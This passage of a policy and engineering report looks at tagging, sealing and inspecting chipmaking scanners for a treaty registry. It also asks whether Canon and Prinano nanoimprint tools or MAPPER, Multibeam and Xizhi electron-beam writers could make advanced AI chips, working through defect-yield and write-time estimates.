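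These results don't give a failure rate for seals on a scanner, because the testers knew each seal well and could practise. But a state would have the same advantages. Tolk says that replacing a part with an identical one is among the easiest ways to defeat a seal, and recommends putting a reflective tag on the seal itself. Inspectors could also take a random sample of seals for laboratory examination, since a cheat wouldn't know in advance which ones they would choose.

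### Marking a scanner

The frame is the best place for the main tag because it is a large, heavy structure that supports the other modules, and owners rarely have a reason to replace it. But if the treaty legally identifies a scanner by its lens, the lens needs its own tag, and the registry should record the lens and frame as a pair. START similarly linked a missile's canister to its first stage.

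A new scanner could receive both tags at the factory, when it gets its registry number. In a scanner that is already installed, the lens may be impossible to reach without a long shutdown. In that case, inspectors could tag the frame and seal the access to the lens, then tag the lens the next time engineers expose it. START made a similar allowance for missiles already in their canisters.

Attaching a tag in a cleanroom risks contamination by dust and vapours. Merkle and colleagues prepared their surfaces with light abrasion and an alcohol wipe, and abrasion makes the kind of dust that a fab filters out. Light at 193 nm can turn organic vapours into deposits on a lens, and tiny amounts of amines, a class of nitrogen compounds, can spoil resist. Sandia's older resin hardens only partly under ultraviolet light because the crystals shade it. The newer version is a two-part epoxy, and many epoxy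 hardeners contain amines. Either material would need a vapour test before a fab allowed it near a scanner, and hardening the tag at the factory would remove much of the risk.

Heat and vibration are easier to manage. Merkle and colleagues tested the older resin from −41 to 71°C, a far wider range than a cleanroom's. The resin starts to soften at about 50°C, so the tag shouldn't go beside a hot component. In their tests, epoxy on painted steel also came away at −50°C because the paint failed. Fabs don't get that cold, but the result is a reason to prefer bare metal.

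A tag weighing a few grams won't disturb a tool's frame weighing tonnes, but pressing a camera against the tool's frame during an exposure might. Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues report that the standard reader docks to a frame around the tag, and that some situations need a reader that works without contact. Smartt, McDaniel and colleagues describe a handheld contactless reader. Inspectors using the standard reader could wait for a maintenance stop.

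If the owner refused to have anything attached to the machine, inspectors could use a tag that stays separate from it. *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept*, by DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, discusses this idea for nuclear warheads. The owner has one tag for each permitted item and, when inspectors arrive at short notice, must show a tag for every item at the site. Glaser, DeLand and colleagues (2016) present a device about 15 cm across, with a tamper-indicating case and a sensor that records movement, so the owner can't rush in tags from another site unnoticed. For scanners, this would let inspectors verify the number at each fab but not identify individual machines.

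### Servicing and broken seals

Engineers open a scanner often, so a seal on every panel would soon become meaningless. Suppose 40 scanners each have seals on ten panels that engineers open once a month. Engineers would break 4,800 seals a year, nearly all for legitimate reasons. If inspectors instead seal only the lens mount, and engineers need to reach it once every five years, inspectors will find about eight broken seals a year.

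Serial numbers and service records are a better way to track parts that wear out, such as laser chambers. Before a planned repair behind a seal, the owner could give notice so that an inspector can watch and then fit a new seal. A fab can't leave a scanner idle for a week after a breakdown, so the treaty should let engineers break a seal in an emergency, provided they film the work and keep the old seal and any parts they remove.

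An inspector who finds a seal broken without prior notice should first photograph it and keep anyone from touching it. The inspector should then read the tags on the frame and, if possible, the lens, and ask for the service log. The registry should list the scanner as unverified in the meantime. If the tags match and the log describes a believable repair, checking the affected parts may be enough. If the lens or stage could have changed, the inspector should repeat the test exposure before fitting a new seal. A laboratory can examine the broken seal for signs that it broke by accident.

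An electronic seal records when a compartment was opened and for how long, which helps inspectors work out what could have been done inside. If the log shows that the lens compartment was open for three hours one night, engineers could have adjusted or cleaned something, but they could hardly have replaced and realigned the lens. A broken wire seal shows only that it was broken at some point since the last visit, perhaps three months earlier. Inspectors face the same uncertainty if an electronic seal's battery dies, so they should pair each electronic seal with a passive one.

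### Small tools

A laboratory electron-beam system is harder to track. Its column, the tube that focuses the beam, may be only about a metre tall, and a few people with a hoist can move it. Laboratories can also turn some electron microscopes into pattern-writing tools by adding a device to switch the beam on and off and electronics to steer it. If they later move those parts to another microscope, a tag on the first one no longer marks the machine that can write patterns.

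Inspectors could tag the vacuum chamber, the column and the pattern-writing electronics separately, and record them as a set. A seal between the column and the chamber would reveal some rebuilding, but it would break often because researchers open columns to clean them or replace the electron source. A movement sensor would be more useful on a small tool than on a scanner, because a small tool is much easier to move. But a laboratory could build an unregistered column from parts, which tags on the old one would not reveal.

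### Costs and evidence

The cost descriptions below are rough estimates, assuming that the treaty body already owns the readers.

| Measure | Cost per tool | What it can prove | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's serial plate | Almost nothing | Which machine the owner says it is | The owner can copy or move it |
| Reflective tag or surface scan | Low, plus an inspector's time | This is the part inspectors marked | Other parts may have changed |
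| Passive seal | Low, plus replacements | Whether someone opened a compartment between visits | Doesn't show when, and skilled tampering may go unseen |
| Remote-reading seal | Higher, with batteries, data links and repairs | When someone opened a compartment | Faults cause alarms, and the owner can cut the link |
| Periodic visit | Highest over time | What is there and how it performs that day | Shows little about the time between visits |

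Quarterly three-day visits by two inspectors to each of eight fabs would take 192 inspector-days a year, not counting travel and reports. Seals that can be read remotely could reduce the visits to perhaps two per fab a year, with extra ones after an alarm. Baker roughly estimates that direct inspection costs for AI data centres would be similar to or lower than the costs states already accept for nuclear nonproliferation. There are far fewer fabs than data centres, but a visit that included test exposures would cost much more than one just to read tags.

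A scanner's control computer could have protection similar to what James Petrie and colleagues proposed for AI processors in 2025. They suggested fitting the processors with a secure enclosure and a small processor that checks how the chip is being used. The enclosure would detect physical interference and could respond by disabling the device. On a scanner, it could also hold a secret key for signing exposure logs. If someone broke in, the enclosure would erase the key, and inspectors would notice that later logs were unsigned. The owner could still fit a different computer and keep printing, and the signatures would provide no evidence about the lens, so the scanner would also need its tags and seals.

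## Can nanoimprint make advanced chips without a scanner?

The tags and seals for scanners centre on the projection lens, but a nanoimprint tool has no lens and stamps its pattern into the resist with a template. Canon has sold a nanoimprint tool for chipmaking since 2023, and the Chinese company Prinano delivered one in 2025. Both makers claim their tools can print lines about as fine as an EUV scanner's. No one has publicly reported making an advanced processor this way, and the method's main supporters expect it to replace scanners for only some of a chip's layers.

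### From master template to wafer

The template is a plate of fused silica, a very pure glass, with the circuit pattern in relief. An electron-beam mask writer draws the pattern on the first template, called the master. *Nanoimprint Lithography* (Koch and Patel, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the writing time at eight hours or more, too slow to repeat for every template. The template maker therefore imprints the master's pattern onto fresh plates and etches it in to make submasters, then copies those the same way to make the working templates that touch the wafers.

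The pattern on a nanoimprint template is the same size as the pattern it prints, whereas a scanner shrinks the mask's pattern fourfold. A template for the critical layers of an advanced chip would therefore need features about 20 nm wide, while the smallest features on today's most advanced masks are about 40 nm wide. However, the tool that writes the template has to cover only a sixteenth of the area it would on a mask.

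Canon's tool patterns the wafer one patch at a time. An inkjet head lays down drops of resist, arranged to match the pattern. Gas pressure bows the template by about 10 micrometres so that its centre touches first and pushes excess resist outwards. The template then flattens, and capillary action draws the liquid into the recesses while the tool makes final sideways adjustments. A flash of ultraviolet light hardens the resist, and the template lifts off in less than a tenth of a second.

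Koch and Patel give about 1.3 seconds for the imprint, plus 10 per cent for changing wafers and other tasks. With 100 patches to a wafer:

time per wafer = 100 × 1.3 × 1.1 = 143 seconds, or about 25 wafers an hour

Canon increases throughput by grouping stations. Four of them together pattern about 100 wafers an hour, compared with an advertised 220 for ASML's EUV scanners and 330 for its DUV scanners.

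### Defects and worn templates

Contact causes two kinds of defect. Random defects appear where resist fails to fill a recess or a printed feature collapses. Repeating defects start when a particle damages the template, and every patch printed afterward has the same flaw.

The best recent defect figures come from Canon. *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography* (Resnick 2026), a talk by an engineer at Canon's American nanoimprint subsidiary, reports 32 measurements over five months, none above 0.03 defects per square centimetre. The measurements come from a test template with lines 20 to 30 nm wide. Resnick considers this defect level stable enough to mass-produce 3D NAND, the flash memory in solid-state drives.

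A large processor is much less forgiving. If defects fall at random and any one of them ruins a chip:

share of chips without a defect = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area × imprinted layers)

NVIDIA's A100 chip covers 8.26 cm². If ten layers were imprinted with 0.03 defects per square centimetre on each, only 8 per cent of chips that size would have no imprint defects. At 0.01 defects per square centimetre, the share would rise to 44 per cent. These estimates are pessimistic because designers can switch off faulty cores and sell the rest of the chip, but they are also optimistic because real circuits are harder to imprint than test lines.

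Repeating defects are worse still for large chips. A patch has room for only one A100, so a flaw in the template would appear in every processor it printed. The same patch holds several memory chips, and the flaw would affect only one of them each time.

Estimates of how long a template lasts differ by a factor of 40. Resnick gives 80 lots, or 2,000 wafers at the usual 25 per lot. Koch and Patel write that customers trying the tool get about 50 wafers from a template, while a scanner's mask lasts for well over 100,000. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of "worn out". Resnick's slide appears to set the limit at a rise of 0.1 defects per square centimetre. That averages 0.86 extra defects per patch, so a template could still be within its rated life for memory but useless for a large processor.

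The templates are also hard to inspect. According to Resnick, electron-beam inspection can detect flaws this small but is too slow, and optical inspection is fast enough but lacks the resolution. Koch and Patel calculate that if a template lasts only 50 wafers, or about two hours of use, inspecting it takes as long as wearing it out. They expect fabs to inspect the master fully and only a sample of the copies. Finding a safe sampling rate could take years.

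### Overlay on a template that bends

Printing fine lines and placing them accurately on the layer below are separate problems. Cegielski, Bolten and colleagues (2018), in *Overlay Accuracy Limitations of Soft Stamp UV Nanoimprint Lithography*, tested a flexible stamp that pressed a whole six-inch wafer at once. The pattern was distorted by about 3 micrometres across the wafer. The researchers reduced the error to below 1.2 micrometres by aligning a second tool to small areas one by one, but that is still hundreds of times too large for an advanced chip.

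Canon avoids most of this distortion by using a stiff template and imprinting one patch at a time. But even stiff glass expands with heat. Fused silica expands by about half a part per million per degree Celsius, so warming by 1°C lengthens a 33 mm pattern by roughly 17 nm.

The tool corrects such errors during the imprint by reading alignment marks through the transparent template. Sixteen small actuators squeeze the template's edges, and a laser steered by tiny mirrors heats selected spots to remove more complicated distortions. Koch and Patel object that the tool reads marks only at the corners of each patch, whereas ASML's scanners read ten times as many across the wafer. The Japanese memory maker Kioxia found that the marks on templates with 14 nm lines gave a weak signal, which its engineers strengthened by making the marks in a separate process. Kioxia's *Evaluation of alignment accuracy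 for nanoimprint lithography* (2022) reports an alignment accuracy of 2 nm with nanoimprint.

Canon's product page for its current tool, *FPA-1200NZ2C*, lists an overlay of 4 nm or better. The fair comparison is with the 2.5 nm between machines that ASML specifies for the NXT:1980Di, a scanner good enough for 7-nanometre production. Resnick reports test results close to ASML's figure, averaging 2.4 nm in one direction and 2.2 nm in the other, for a layer imprinted over one from an immersion scanner. A label on the plot suggests that the data may date from 2021. These results are less comparable with ASML's figure than Canon's 4 nm is, because ASML's figure is a specification that every machine has to meet.

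### Canon's machine and its trials

Canon originally hoped nanoimprint would reach mass production in 2019, according to Asia Times' *Canon on cusp of nanoimprint chip-making revolution* (2022). By late 2022 Kioxia had nanoimprint equipment in its Yokkaichi plant and reportedly planned to start mass production with it in 2025. There is no public confirmation that it did.

The FPA-1200NZ2C went on sale on 13 October 2023. Canon (2024) announced that it was shipping one on 26 September 2024 to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a consortium that would use it for research and prototypes. Koch and Patel write that a year later, Kioxia and the American memory maker Micron were still only trying the tool out. There is little evidence on SK hynix, the South Korean memory maker. Ferra.ru's *Canon начнет выпуск установок для нанопечатной литографии уже в этом году* relays a report that SK hynix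 had tested Canon's machines, but gives no results. Intel has probably evaluated the technology as well, since it supplied some of the data in Resnick's talk.

| Property | Canon's figure | Koch and Patel |
|---|---|---|
| Finest line | 14 nm, with 10 nm expected from better templates | Customers suggest splitting patterns finer than 20 nm |
| Overlay | 4 nm specified, 2.2 to 2.4 nm in tests | About four times too large |
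| Throughput | Not in the specifications | 25 wafers an hour per station, 100 for four |
| Defects | At most 0.03 per cm² on a test template | Customers call defects the biggest weakness |
| Template life | 80 lots, about 2,000 wafers | About 50 wafers |
| Price | Not in the specifications | About a tenth of an EUV scanner's |

TrendForce's *China’s Prinano Claims 8-inch Photonic Chip Mass Production Using Nanoimprint Tech* (2026) cites a separate price estimate from Nikkei of several billion yen. Three billion yen would be about $19 million.

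The tool has improved greatly since its pilot version of 2015 and 2016, which patterned 15 wafers an hour with an overlay of 5 to 7 nm and about one defect per square centimetre, according to the patent-analysis company PatSnap. Defects have therefore fallen at least 30-fold in a decade, if the earlier and current figures count the same things.

Canon (2026) also announced equipment for 2027 that smooths the wafer by pressing a flat glass plate onto it, using the same inkjet method. Smoother wafers would help nanoimprint too, since bumps spoil both filling and overlay. *Canon возвращается в большую игру* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company introduced its first new dry ArF scanner in 24 years, with a throughput of 235 wafers an hour and an overlay of 4 nm. Both products should be easier to sell than tools that imprint circuits, but neither means that Canon has given up on those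 tools.

### Why memory comes first

Memory chips contain billions of identical cells, and makers add spare ones to replace any that fail. Logic chips lack this redundancy, so they often need far fewer defects, as Canon's engineers acknowledge in *Nanoimprint lithography performance advances for new application spaces* (Ifuku, Yonekawa and colleagues, 2024). For DRAM, a computer's working memory, the paper gives an overlay limit of 15 to 20 per cent of the half-pitch on some critical layers, or 2.1 to 2.8 nm at a half-pitch of 14 nm. NAND flash tolerates more. Canon's overlay test results just meet the limit for these DRAM layers, but its specification does not.

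Micron engineer Tomohiro Iwaki was cautiously positive about nanoimprint at a 2024 conference, according to SPIE's *Nanoimprint lithography coming into its own*. He said the overlay was generally good enough for the tightest pitch, but that defect levels still needed checking and short-lived templates might cost too much. He saw nanoimprint as a complement to EUV, for less demanding DRAM layers with pitches down to 40 nm. The finest wires in TSMC's 7-nanometre process have the same pitch, but "five-nanometre" wires are closer together.

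The strongest claim for logic comes from Dai Nippon Printing (DNP), which makes templates for Canon's tool. DNP (2025) announced a template with 10 nm lines, made by doubling the density of lines in a pattern from an electron-beam writer, and described it as suitable for "1.4-nanometre" logic chips. It plans mass production in 2027 and suggests that chipmakers without EUV could use it for part of the work EUV does. DNP hopes to increase nanoimprint sales by only 4 billion yen (about $26 million) in fiscal 2030. The announcement gives no defect or overlay figures.

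Koch and Patel accept that nanoimprint matches EUV on resolution and would cost perhaps a quarter as much per wafer, not counting the templates. They think overlay can be fixed but see no clear way to make the templates last. Their view is somewhat credible because it is based on public statements by Kioxia and Micron, which would both gain from a cheaper alternative to EUV. It dates from late 2025, before Resnick's talk, but Resnick himself says that how chipmakers use nanoimprint will depend on defects.

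For commercial AI processors, the doubters have the better case. A government willing to accept low yields might still get some chips, particularly if it divided a large processor into smaller ones. At Canon's rate of 0.03 defects per cm² per layer, a 1 cm² chip with ten imprinted layers has a 74 per cent chance of escaping random defects, compared with 8 per cent for the A100. With smaller chips, a template flaw would also spoil only one of the eight or so in a patch.

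The other layers would still need a scanner with good overlay. SMEE's KrF scanner has a contract overlay specification of 15 nm, so it could misplace the next layer by most of the width of a 20 nm wire, however good the imprint beneath it. Imprinting every layer would avoid scanners, but with 40 layers at the same defect density, only about 30 per cent of the small chips would have no random defects, and hardly any chips the size of an A100 would. Template flaws and overlay errors, which this estimate excludes, would reduce the yield further. Nanoimprint is therefore a more plausible substitute for EUV than for scanners in general.

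### Prinano and the PL-SR

Prinano, founded in Hangzhou in 2017, delivered its first PL-SR tool to a Chinese maker of speciality chips in August 2025. Like Canon's machine, it uses inkjet resist and a stiff template, and imprints 300 mm wafers patch by patch. Tom's Hardware's *China-based firm delivers its first chipmaking tool that stamps nanoscale processor designs* lists the company's claims, including that the tool prints lines finer than 10 nm and leaves less than 10 nm of resist beneath the pattern, with the thickness varying by less than 2 nm.

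Prinano did not disclose the tool's overlay. In its white paper, it says only that the industry needs overlay better than 10 nm, and eventually near 1 nm. Van Gerven (2025), in *China’s Prinano delivers first domestic nanoimprint litho tool*, also describes the overlay and throughput as unclear. The leftover film affects how evenly the pattern etches, but its thickness does not show whether one layer lines up with another.

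Accounts of the delivery differ on how far testing had got. The Chinese trade site EEFocus reports that the tool passed acceptance on 1 August, while Tom's Hardware describes it as ready for production once it passes the customer's tests. Both could be right, since acceptance and the customer's tests are separate steps. Prinano says it has completed initial validation for memory, small displays, chips that process light, and packaging, but does not mention processors.

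Prinano's next announcement, in June 2026, was even further from AI chips. The company claimed to have validated mass production of photonic chips, which carry signals as light, on 200 mm wafers. It used a different tool, the PL-AS, which presses the whole wafer at once. TrendForce reports that the tool's alignment precision is below 100 nm and that Prinano doesn't intend to compete in AI chips. If 100 nm is near the tool's limit, the PL-AS couldn't align the layers of an advanced processor accurately enough, even if it could print fine enough lines.

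### Finding and recording imprint tools

Vendor records exist for Canon's exported tools but not for Prinano's tools in Chinese fabs. Koch and Patel warn that Japanese export controls do not prevent a buyer from re-exporting a Canon tool, so one could reach a Chinese fab while Canon's records still listed its first owner. Canon would need to confirm each tool's location at every service visit.

Imprint tools are easier to hide than EUV scanners. The body of Canon's two-station machine is 2.7 metres wide, 6.6 metres long and 2.8 metres high, and it doesn't need a laser on the floor below, as an EUV scanner does. Koch and Patel estimate that it uses about 100 kW, based on Canon's claim of a 90 per cent saving over EUV. It still needs a cleanroom and the rest of a fab around it. *Nanoimprint performance improvements for high volume semiconductor device manufacturing* (Shudo, Torii and colleagues,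 2024) explains that the units are compact enough to cluster because they have no wide lenses or costly light sources. The registry should therefore count stations, since one entry for "a machine" could mean 25 wafers an hour or 100.

The material balance for scanners would miss nanoimprint tools because it counts projection lenses and excimer lasers, which nanoimprint tools lack. Inspectors would instead have to count wafer stages and the heads that hold the template, and tag each station's frame.

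Inspectors could also trace templates. Those with fine features are first made with an electron-beam mask writer, but monitoring a state's mask writers would not be enough, because the state could import a single master template and copy it. Canon's replication tool has a target throughput of four templates an hour. According to Resnick, such tools are at only two sites, a DNP plant and Canon's own site in Utsunomiya. The registry should therefore cover replication tools as well.

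Inspectors could also estimate how many wafers a fab has patterned by counting the templates it has used up, much as they could count worn-out laser chambers for scanners. For now the estimate would be very rough. A fab that used up 100 templates in a year might have patterned 5,000 wafer layers or 200,000, depending on whose figure for template life is right. Inspectors could narrow this range by running one template until it failed. At 25 wafers an hour, the test would take about two hours if Koch and Patel are right and more than three days if Canon is.

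## Can electron-beam and other maskless tools make advanced chips in quantity?

A fab can also draw the circuit directly onto the wafer with an electron beam, using a data file instead of a mask or template. Electron beams draw finer lines than any scanner prints, but they are slow, and slowest on the finest patterns. The tools on sale today suit prototypes and specialised chips. Nobody has publicly reported using one to make AI accelerators in bulk.

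### How the beam writes

An electron-beam tool works in a vacuum. A heated source emits electrons, a high voltage accelerates them, and lenses focus them to a spot a few nanometres wide on the resist. The electrons change the resist much as light does in a scanner. Electric or magnetic fields steer the beam within a small area, often a millimetre across or less, and a device called a blanker pushes the beam aside between shapes. When the area is finished, the stage moves the wafer to the next one.

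Resolution is not the main obstacle. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Innovative Photoresist Chemistry Brings Angstrom-Scale Patterning Within Reach* shows single lines 3 nm wide, written by electron beam in a new resist. Dense patterns are harder, because electrons scatter in the resist and bounce back from the wafer, partly exposing the gaps between lines. With most resists, engineers struggle to make lines and gaps narrower than 20 to 25 nm. The finest wires in a "five-nanometre" process are about 15 nm wide, so even a fab with electron beams might have to split its densest layers into several patterns.

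### Write time

A scanner exposes a patch in one sweep, while a single electron beam has to deliver charge to one spot after another. As in the test exposures, the minimum time for a layer is

write time = dose × written area / beam current

An electron beam of 100 nanoamperes would take about 59 hours to write one layer on a 300 mm wafer, if the pattern covered 30 per cent of the wafer and the resist needed a dose (charge per unit area) of 100 microcoulombs (µC) per cm². The wafer has an area of 707 cm², so the pattern covers 212 cm² and needs 21,200 µC. The beam delivers 0.1 µC a second, so writing the layer takes 212,000 seconds. Stage movements and alignment would add to that. *TWINSCAN* (Timings, 2021) describes ASML's first dry NXT scanner, shipped in 2020, as the first lithography system to pass 300 wafers an hour. At that rate, it could pattern more than 17,000 wafers in 59 hours.

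Laboratories often work much more slowly. *Dispersive Microwave Sensing for Quantum Computing with Floating Electrons* (2026) describes a quantum device written with a beam of about 1 nA and a dose of about 230 µC/cm². At those settings, the 30 per cent pattern would take about a year and a half to write. This speed is acceptable for a laboratory writing a device a few millimetres wide.

### Why a stronger beam doesn't solve the problem

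Electrons repel each other, so packing more of them into one beam spreads the beam and blurs the spot. *MAPPER*, a 2008 paper by Slot, Wieland and colleagues on a Dutch multi-beam machine, puts the usual limit at 200 nanoamperes (nA) per beam for lines 45 nm wide. The beam in the example carries half that, 100 nA, so the 59-hour figure is already based on a fairly strong beam, and finer lines would need a weaker one.

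A more sensitive resist would need fewer electrons, but *Advanced scanning probe lithography* (2015) explains that the chemistry that makes resists more sensitive also blurs the pattern. A low dose causes a second problem, called shot noise. Electrons arrive at random, so a spot that should receive N of them receives a number that varies with a standard deviation of √N. Slot and colleagues wanted three standard deviations to stay within 5 per cent of the dose:

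3 / √N = 0.05, so N = 3,600

They rounded this up to 4,000 electrons for each 45 by 45 nm square, or about 30 µC/cm². A 15 by 15 nm square has a ninth of the area but needs the same number of electrons, so the dose rises to about 285 µC/cm². At that dose, the same 100 nA beam would take a week to write the layer in the example.

Modern machines still have this problem. SemiWiki reports that line width varies by 15 to 20 per cent for features of about 20 nm drawn with multiple beams, and that a higher dose would increase writing time proportionally unless the machine had more beams.

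Engineers summarise the combined effect in Tennant's law, an empirical rule that Kazazis, Tseng and Ekinci (2018), in *Improving the Resolution and Throughput of Achromatic Talbot Lithography*, state as

area written per hour = constant × (resolution)⁵

Halving the feature size makes writing 32 times slower. Shot noise would account for a factor of four, since the dose per unit area quadruples. The remaining factor of eight would have to come from other causes, such as weaker beams and less sensitive resists. This relationship describes how tools have performed, and a new design can write faster than it implies by writing many spots at once.

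Low speed also limits more exotic maskless tools. One method uses a heated needle to remove resist on contact and needs no vacuum. *Advanced scanning probe lithography* reports a resolution of 10 nm and a speed of at most 100,000 square micrometres an hour for this method. At that speed, one needle would need about 80 years to cover a 300 mm wafer.

### MAPPER's thousands of beams

MAPPER Lithography, a spin-off of Delft University of Technology founded in 2000, tried to get around the limit on current by dividing it among thousands of beams. Its 2008 design had a target of ten wafers an hour with 45 nm lines. Slot and colleagues calculated that this needed 150 µA on the wafer, about 10,000 times the current in a typical electron microscope. The design split this current into 13,000 beams of about 12 nA each and kept them apart all the way down so that the electrons never crowded together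 at one point.

The write-time formula reproduces their figure. They assumed 69 patches of 26 by 33 mm, each written twice in case some beams failed, for a total of 1,184 cm². At a dose of 30 µC/cm² and a current of 150 µA, writing that area takes 237 seconds per wafer, or 15 wafers an hour, excluding loading and alignment.

Using so many beams created two further problems, heat and data volume. At the 100 kilovolts (kV) common in laboratory tools, 150 µA would put 15 watts into the wafer. A 300 mm silicon wafer expands by almost 800 nm for each degree it warms, and the machine's total allowed overlay error was 8 nm. MAPPER therefore used 5 kV, which cut the heat to 0.75 watts. The data volume was large because each beam had to switch on and off separately, and the designers divided every 45 nm square into 400 points to control line edges. A full patch contained 170 trillion points, which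 had to be written in 1.7 seconds. MAPPER sent each beam its data through a separate optical fibre, at about 7.6 billion points a second per beam.

In its first demonstration, the machine had 110 beams and wrote on a stationary piece of silicon 15 mm square. Of the 99 beams that reached the silicon, 72 printed clear 45 nm lines, 25 were out of focus and two had broken fibres. In a separate test with 40 nm lines, line widths matched well between beams, but the width of each beam's lines varied by 7 nm along their length, against a target of less than 4 nm.

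Resolution then improved. In 2012 the French research institute CEA-Leti, working with TSMC and others, used MAPPER's technology to print 22 nm lines and contact holes, according to Semiconductor Digest's *MAPPER Lithography tech resolves 22nm lines, spaces, contact holes in CEA-Leti work* (2012). Speed and overlay fell short of MAPPER's targets. Its first product, the FLX-1200, had 65,000 beams and was meant to write one wafer an hour. By August 2017 the machine at Leti had enough beam current to write a wafer in about 85 minutes, some 14 times slower than the 2008 target. MAPPER judged it capable of 15 nm overlay if engineers calibrated the mirrors used to track its stage and matched it to the tool that had printed the earlier layer. That was nearly twice the 8 nm budget the company had set for 45 nm lines.

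MAPPER ran out of money in late 2018, and a court declared it bankrupt on 28 December. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reports that MAPPER had about 270 staff and had received €21.4 million in state support in 2010. A month after the bankruptcy, ASML agreed to buy MAPPER's intellectual property and offered jobs to most of its employees (ASML, 2019). ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, said that MAPPER used electron beams for a different purpose from ASML, which sells electron-beam machines for inspecting wafers. He also mentioned job openings in ASML's EUV programmes. The announcement included no plan to continue work on MAPPER's writing machine.

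MAPPER's bankruptcy is good evidence that the technology was hard to sell, but weaker evidence about what a government could do with it. MAPPER had to compete with scanners on cost. A state that could not buy the best scanners would not face that competition, and it could read MAPPER's public patents and papers. It would still have to solve the overlay problem, which MAPPER had not solved after 18 years.

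### Multibeam

Multibeam's approach is the closest today to MAPPER's, though it uses far fewer beams. David Lam founded the company in California in 2010, three decades after he founded the equipment maker Lam Research. LaPedus reports in *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* that Multibeam's new MBX machine has about 18 small columns, each with one beam and its own controls. The columns write different parts of the wafer in parallel and keep writing while the stage moves.

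Multibeam shipped its first machine to SkyWater, an American contract chipmaker, in July 2024, according to Wikiwand's *Multibeam Corporation*. It later raised $31 million from investors including the investment arms of Lam Research and the chipmaker UMC, according to Converge Digest's *Multibeam Raises $31M for its Expand E-Beam Lithography*. In July 2026 Multibeam (2026) announced its first order from Taiwan, an MBX that National Tsing Hua University will receive in 2027 and use for research, some of it with Taiwanese chipmakers.

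Multibeam's *Our Products* lists a typical speed for the MBX of one to two wafers an hour per writing chamber, with up to three chambers per machine. The smallest features it can write are 30 nm when isolated and 50 nm when dense. An immersion scanner prints dense 38 nm lines in one exposure, so the MBX is both slower and coarser on dense patterns. Multibeam specifies overlay only as less than 30 per cent of the line width, which allows an error of up to 15 nm for 50 nm lines.

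These figures come from the maker, which gives the speed without stating the dose or the share of the wafer that the beams write. By the formula, writing 212 cm² in an hour with 18 beams would require about 100 nA per beam at 30 µC/cm². At 100 µC/cm², each beam would need about 330 nA, well over the 200 nA that Slot and colleagues thought possible for 45 nm lines. The MBX probably reaches one or two wafers an hour on coarse or sparse patterns, or with a very sensitive resist. Multibeam also advertises 25 wafers an hour for writing identification codes on chips, which cover very little of the wafer.

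Multibeam doesn't claim to compete for advanced processors. Its president, Ken MacWilliams, told LaPedus that its markets, such as photonics, quantum devices and packaging, "do not need EUV".

### Xizhi

In August 2025 Zhejiang University presented Xizhi as China's first home-made commercial electron-beam writer. The Hangzhou government's *China unveils first homegrown electron beam lithography machine* (2025) lists a voltage of 100 kV, an accuracy of 0.6 nm and a line width of 8 nm. The team intends it for quantum chips and for the early development of other chips, when designs change often and making a new mask each time would be expensive. Export controls had kept some leading Chinese institutes from buying such tools abroad, and TrendForce reports that several were already discussing buying Xizhi.

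Wccftech's *China Reportedly Develops Lithography Machine, Not Comparable to ASML’s High‑NA EUV* compares the 0.6 nm figure with ASML's newest EUV scanners, although it adds that Xizhi writes point by point and can take hours. None of the accounts explains what the figure measures. It might be the smallest step by which the tool can move its beam, which would indicate little about how well it places one layer on another. The difference between the two may be large. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Electron Beam Direct Write Lithography System (EBL)* lists an older single-beam tool, the EBPG 5200, that also draws 8 nm lines but has an overlay of ±12 nm.

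No beam current, throughput or overlay figures are public for Xizhi. Its announced purpose is believable, because a single 100 kV beam would face the limits described above. It matters more for a registry that a Chinese university can now build and sell such tools, because those sales won't appear in a foreign maker's records.

| Tool | Beams | Finest lines | Overlay | Speed on 300 mm wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
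| EBPG 5200 (Shanghai Jiao Tong University) | 1 | 8 nm | ±12 nm | Takes substrates only up to 200 mm |
| Xizhi (Hangzhou government) | 1 | 8 nm claimed | Not published | Not published |
| MAPPER FLX-1200, 2017 | 65,000 | 42 nm, dense | 15 nm, after calibration | About 0.7 an hour |
| Multibeam MBX | About 18 | 30 nm isolated, 50 nm dense | Up to 15 nm for 50 nm lines | 1 to 2 an hour per chamber |
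| ASML NXT:1980Di scanner | None | 38 nm, dense | 1.6 to 2.5 nm | 275 an hour |

### Laser direct-write

A laser direct-write tool draws with a focused spot of light, or with a chip of tiny mirrors that projects many spots at once. It needs no vacuum and is much faster than an electron beam on coarse patterns. Packaging plants use such tools to draw the wiring between chips. Because the pattern is stored as data, the tool can measure where each chip was placed and adjust the wiring to match. Mask makers use them for masks with less demanding patterns.

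Diffraction limits the resolution of laser tools, as it does for scanners. With a common laser wavelength of 405 nm and a numerical aperture of 0.9, the smallest possible half-pitch is 0.25 × 405 / 0.9 ≈ 113 nm. Commercial tools usually draw larger features, from several hundred nanometres to several micrometres. Multibeam, a competitor, claims ten times the precision of laser tools, which is consistent with the physics.

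Multiple patterning would not close the gap in practice. Halving the line spacing three times would in theory reduce it from 113 nm to 14 nm, but this produces only regular lines. The fab would still need a tool that can make and place small features to cut those lines and connect them to the layers above. A designer could also shorten the wavelength to 193 nm and put water under the lens, but that tool would need an immersion scanner's lens and laser, so inspectors who counted those parts would find it.

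### Letting scanners do most of the work

Electron beams are more useful when they write only a small part of each layer. Many advanced layers consist of parallel lines that the fab cuts into separate wires. In complementary electron-beam lithography, a scanner prints the lines and an electron beam writes only the cuts. If the cuts cover 5 per cent of the wafer instead of 30, the layer in the example takes about 10 hours instead of 59. Eighteen beams would finish it in 33 minutes.

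A version of this has worked in a fab. *Leti and Mapper develop individualized chips with maskless lithography in CMOS process* (Embedded Computing Design, 2018) describes how the two organisations used the FLX-1200 to add one extra layer to otherwise conventional chips, giving each chip its own security code. This was easier than cutting the finest wires, because a code can go wherever the chip has room.

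Whether a tool can make the cuts depends on its overlay. In the finest wiring of a 7-nanometre process, the lines and the gaps between them are both 20 nm wide. A cut has to sever one line completely without nicking its neighbours. The best width is 40 nm, which reaches 10 nm into the gap on each side and lets the cut be up to 10 nm off centre. For the 15 nm lines of a "five-nanometre" process, the margin is 7.5 nm. Errors in the size of the cut reduce these margins. MAPPER's 15 nm overlay would fail in both cases. Multibeam's specification allows an error of up to 12 nm for a 40 nm feature, so an MBX would have to do better than its specification.

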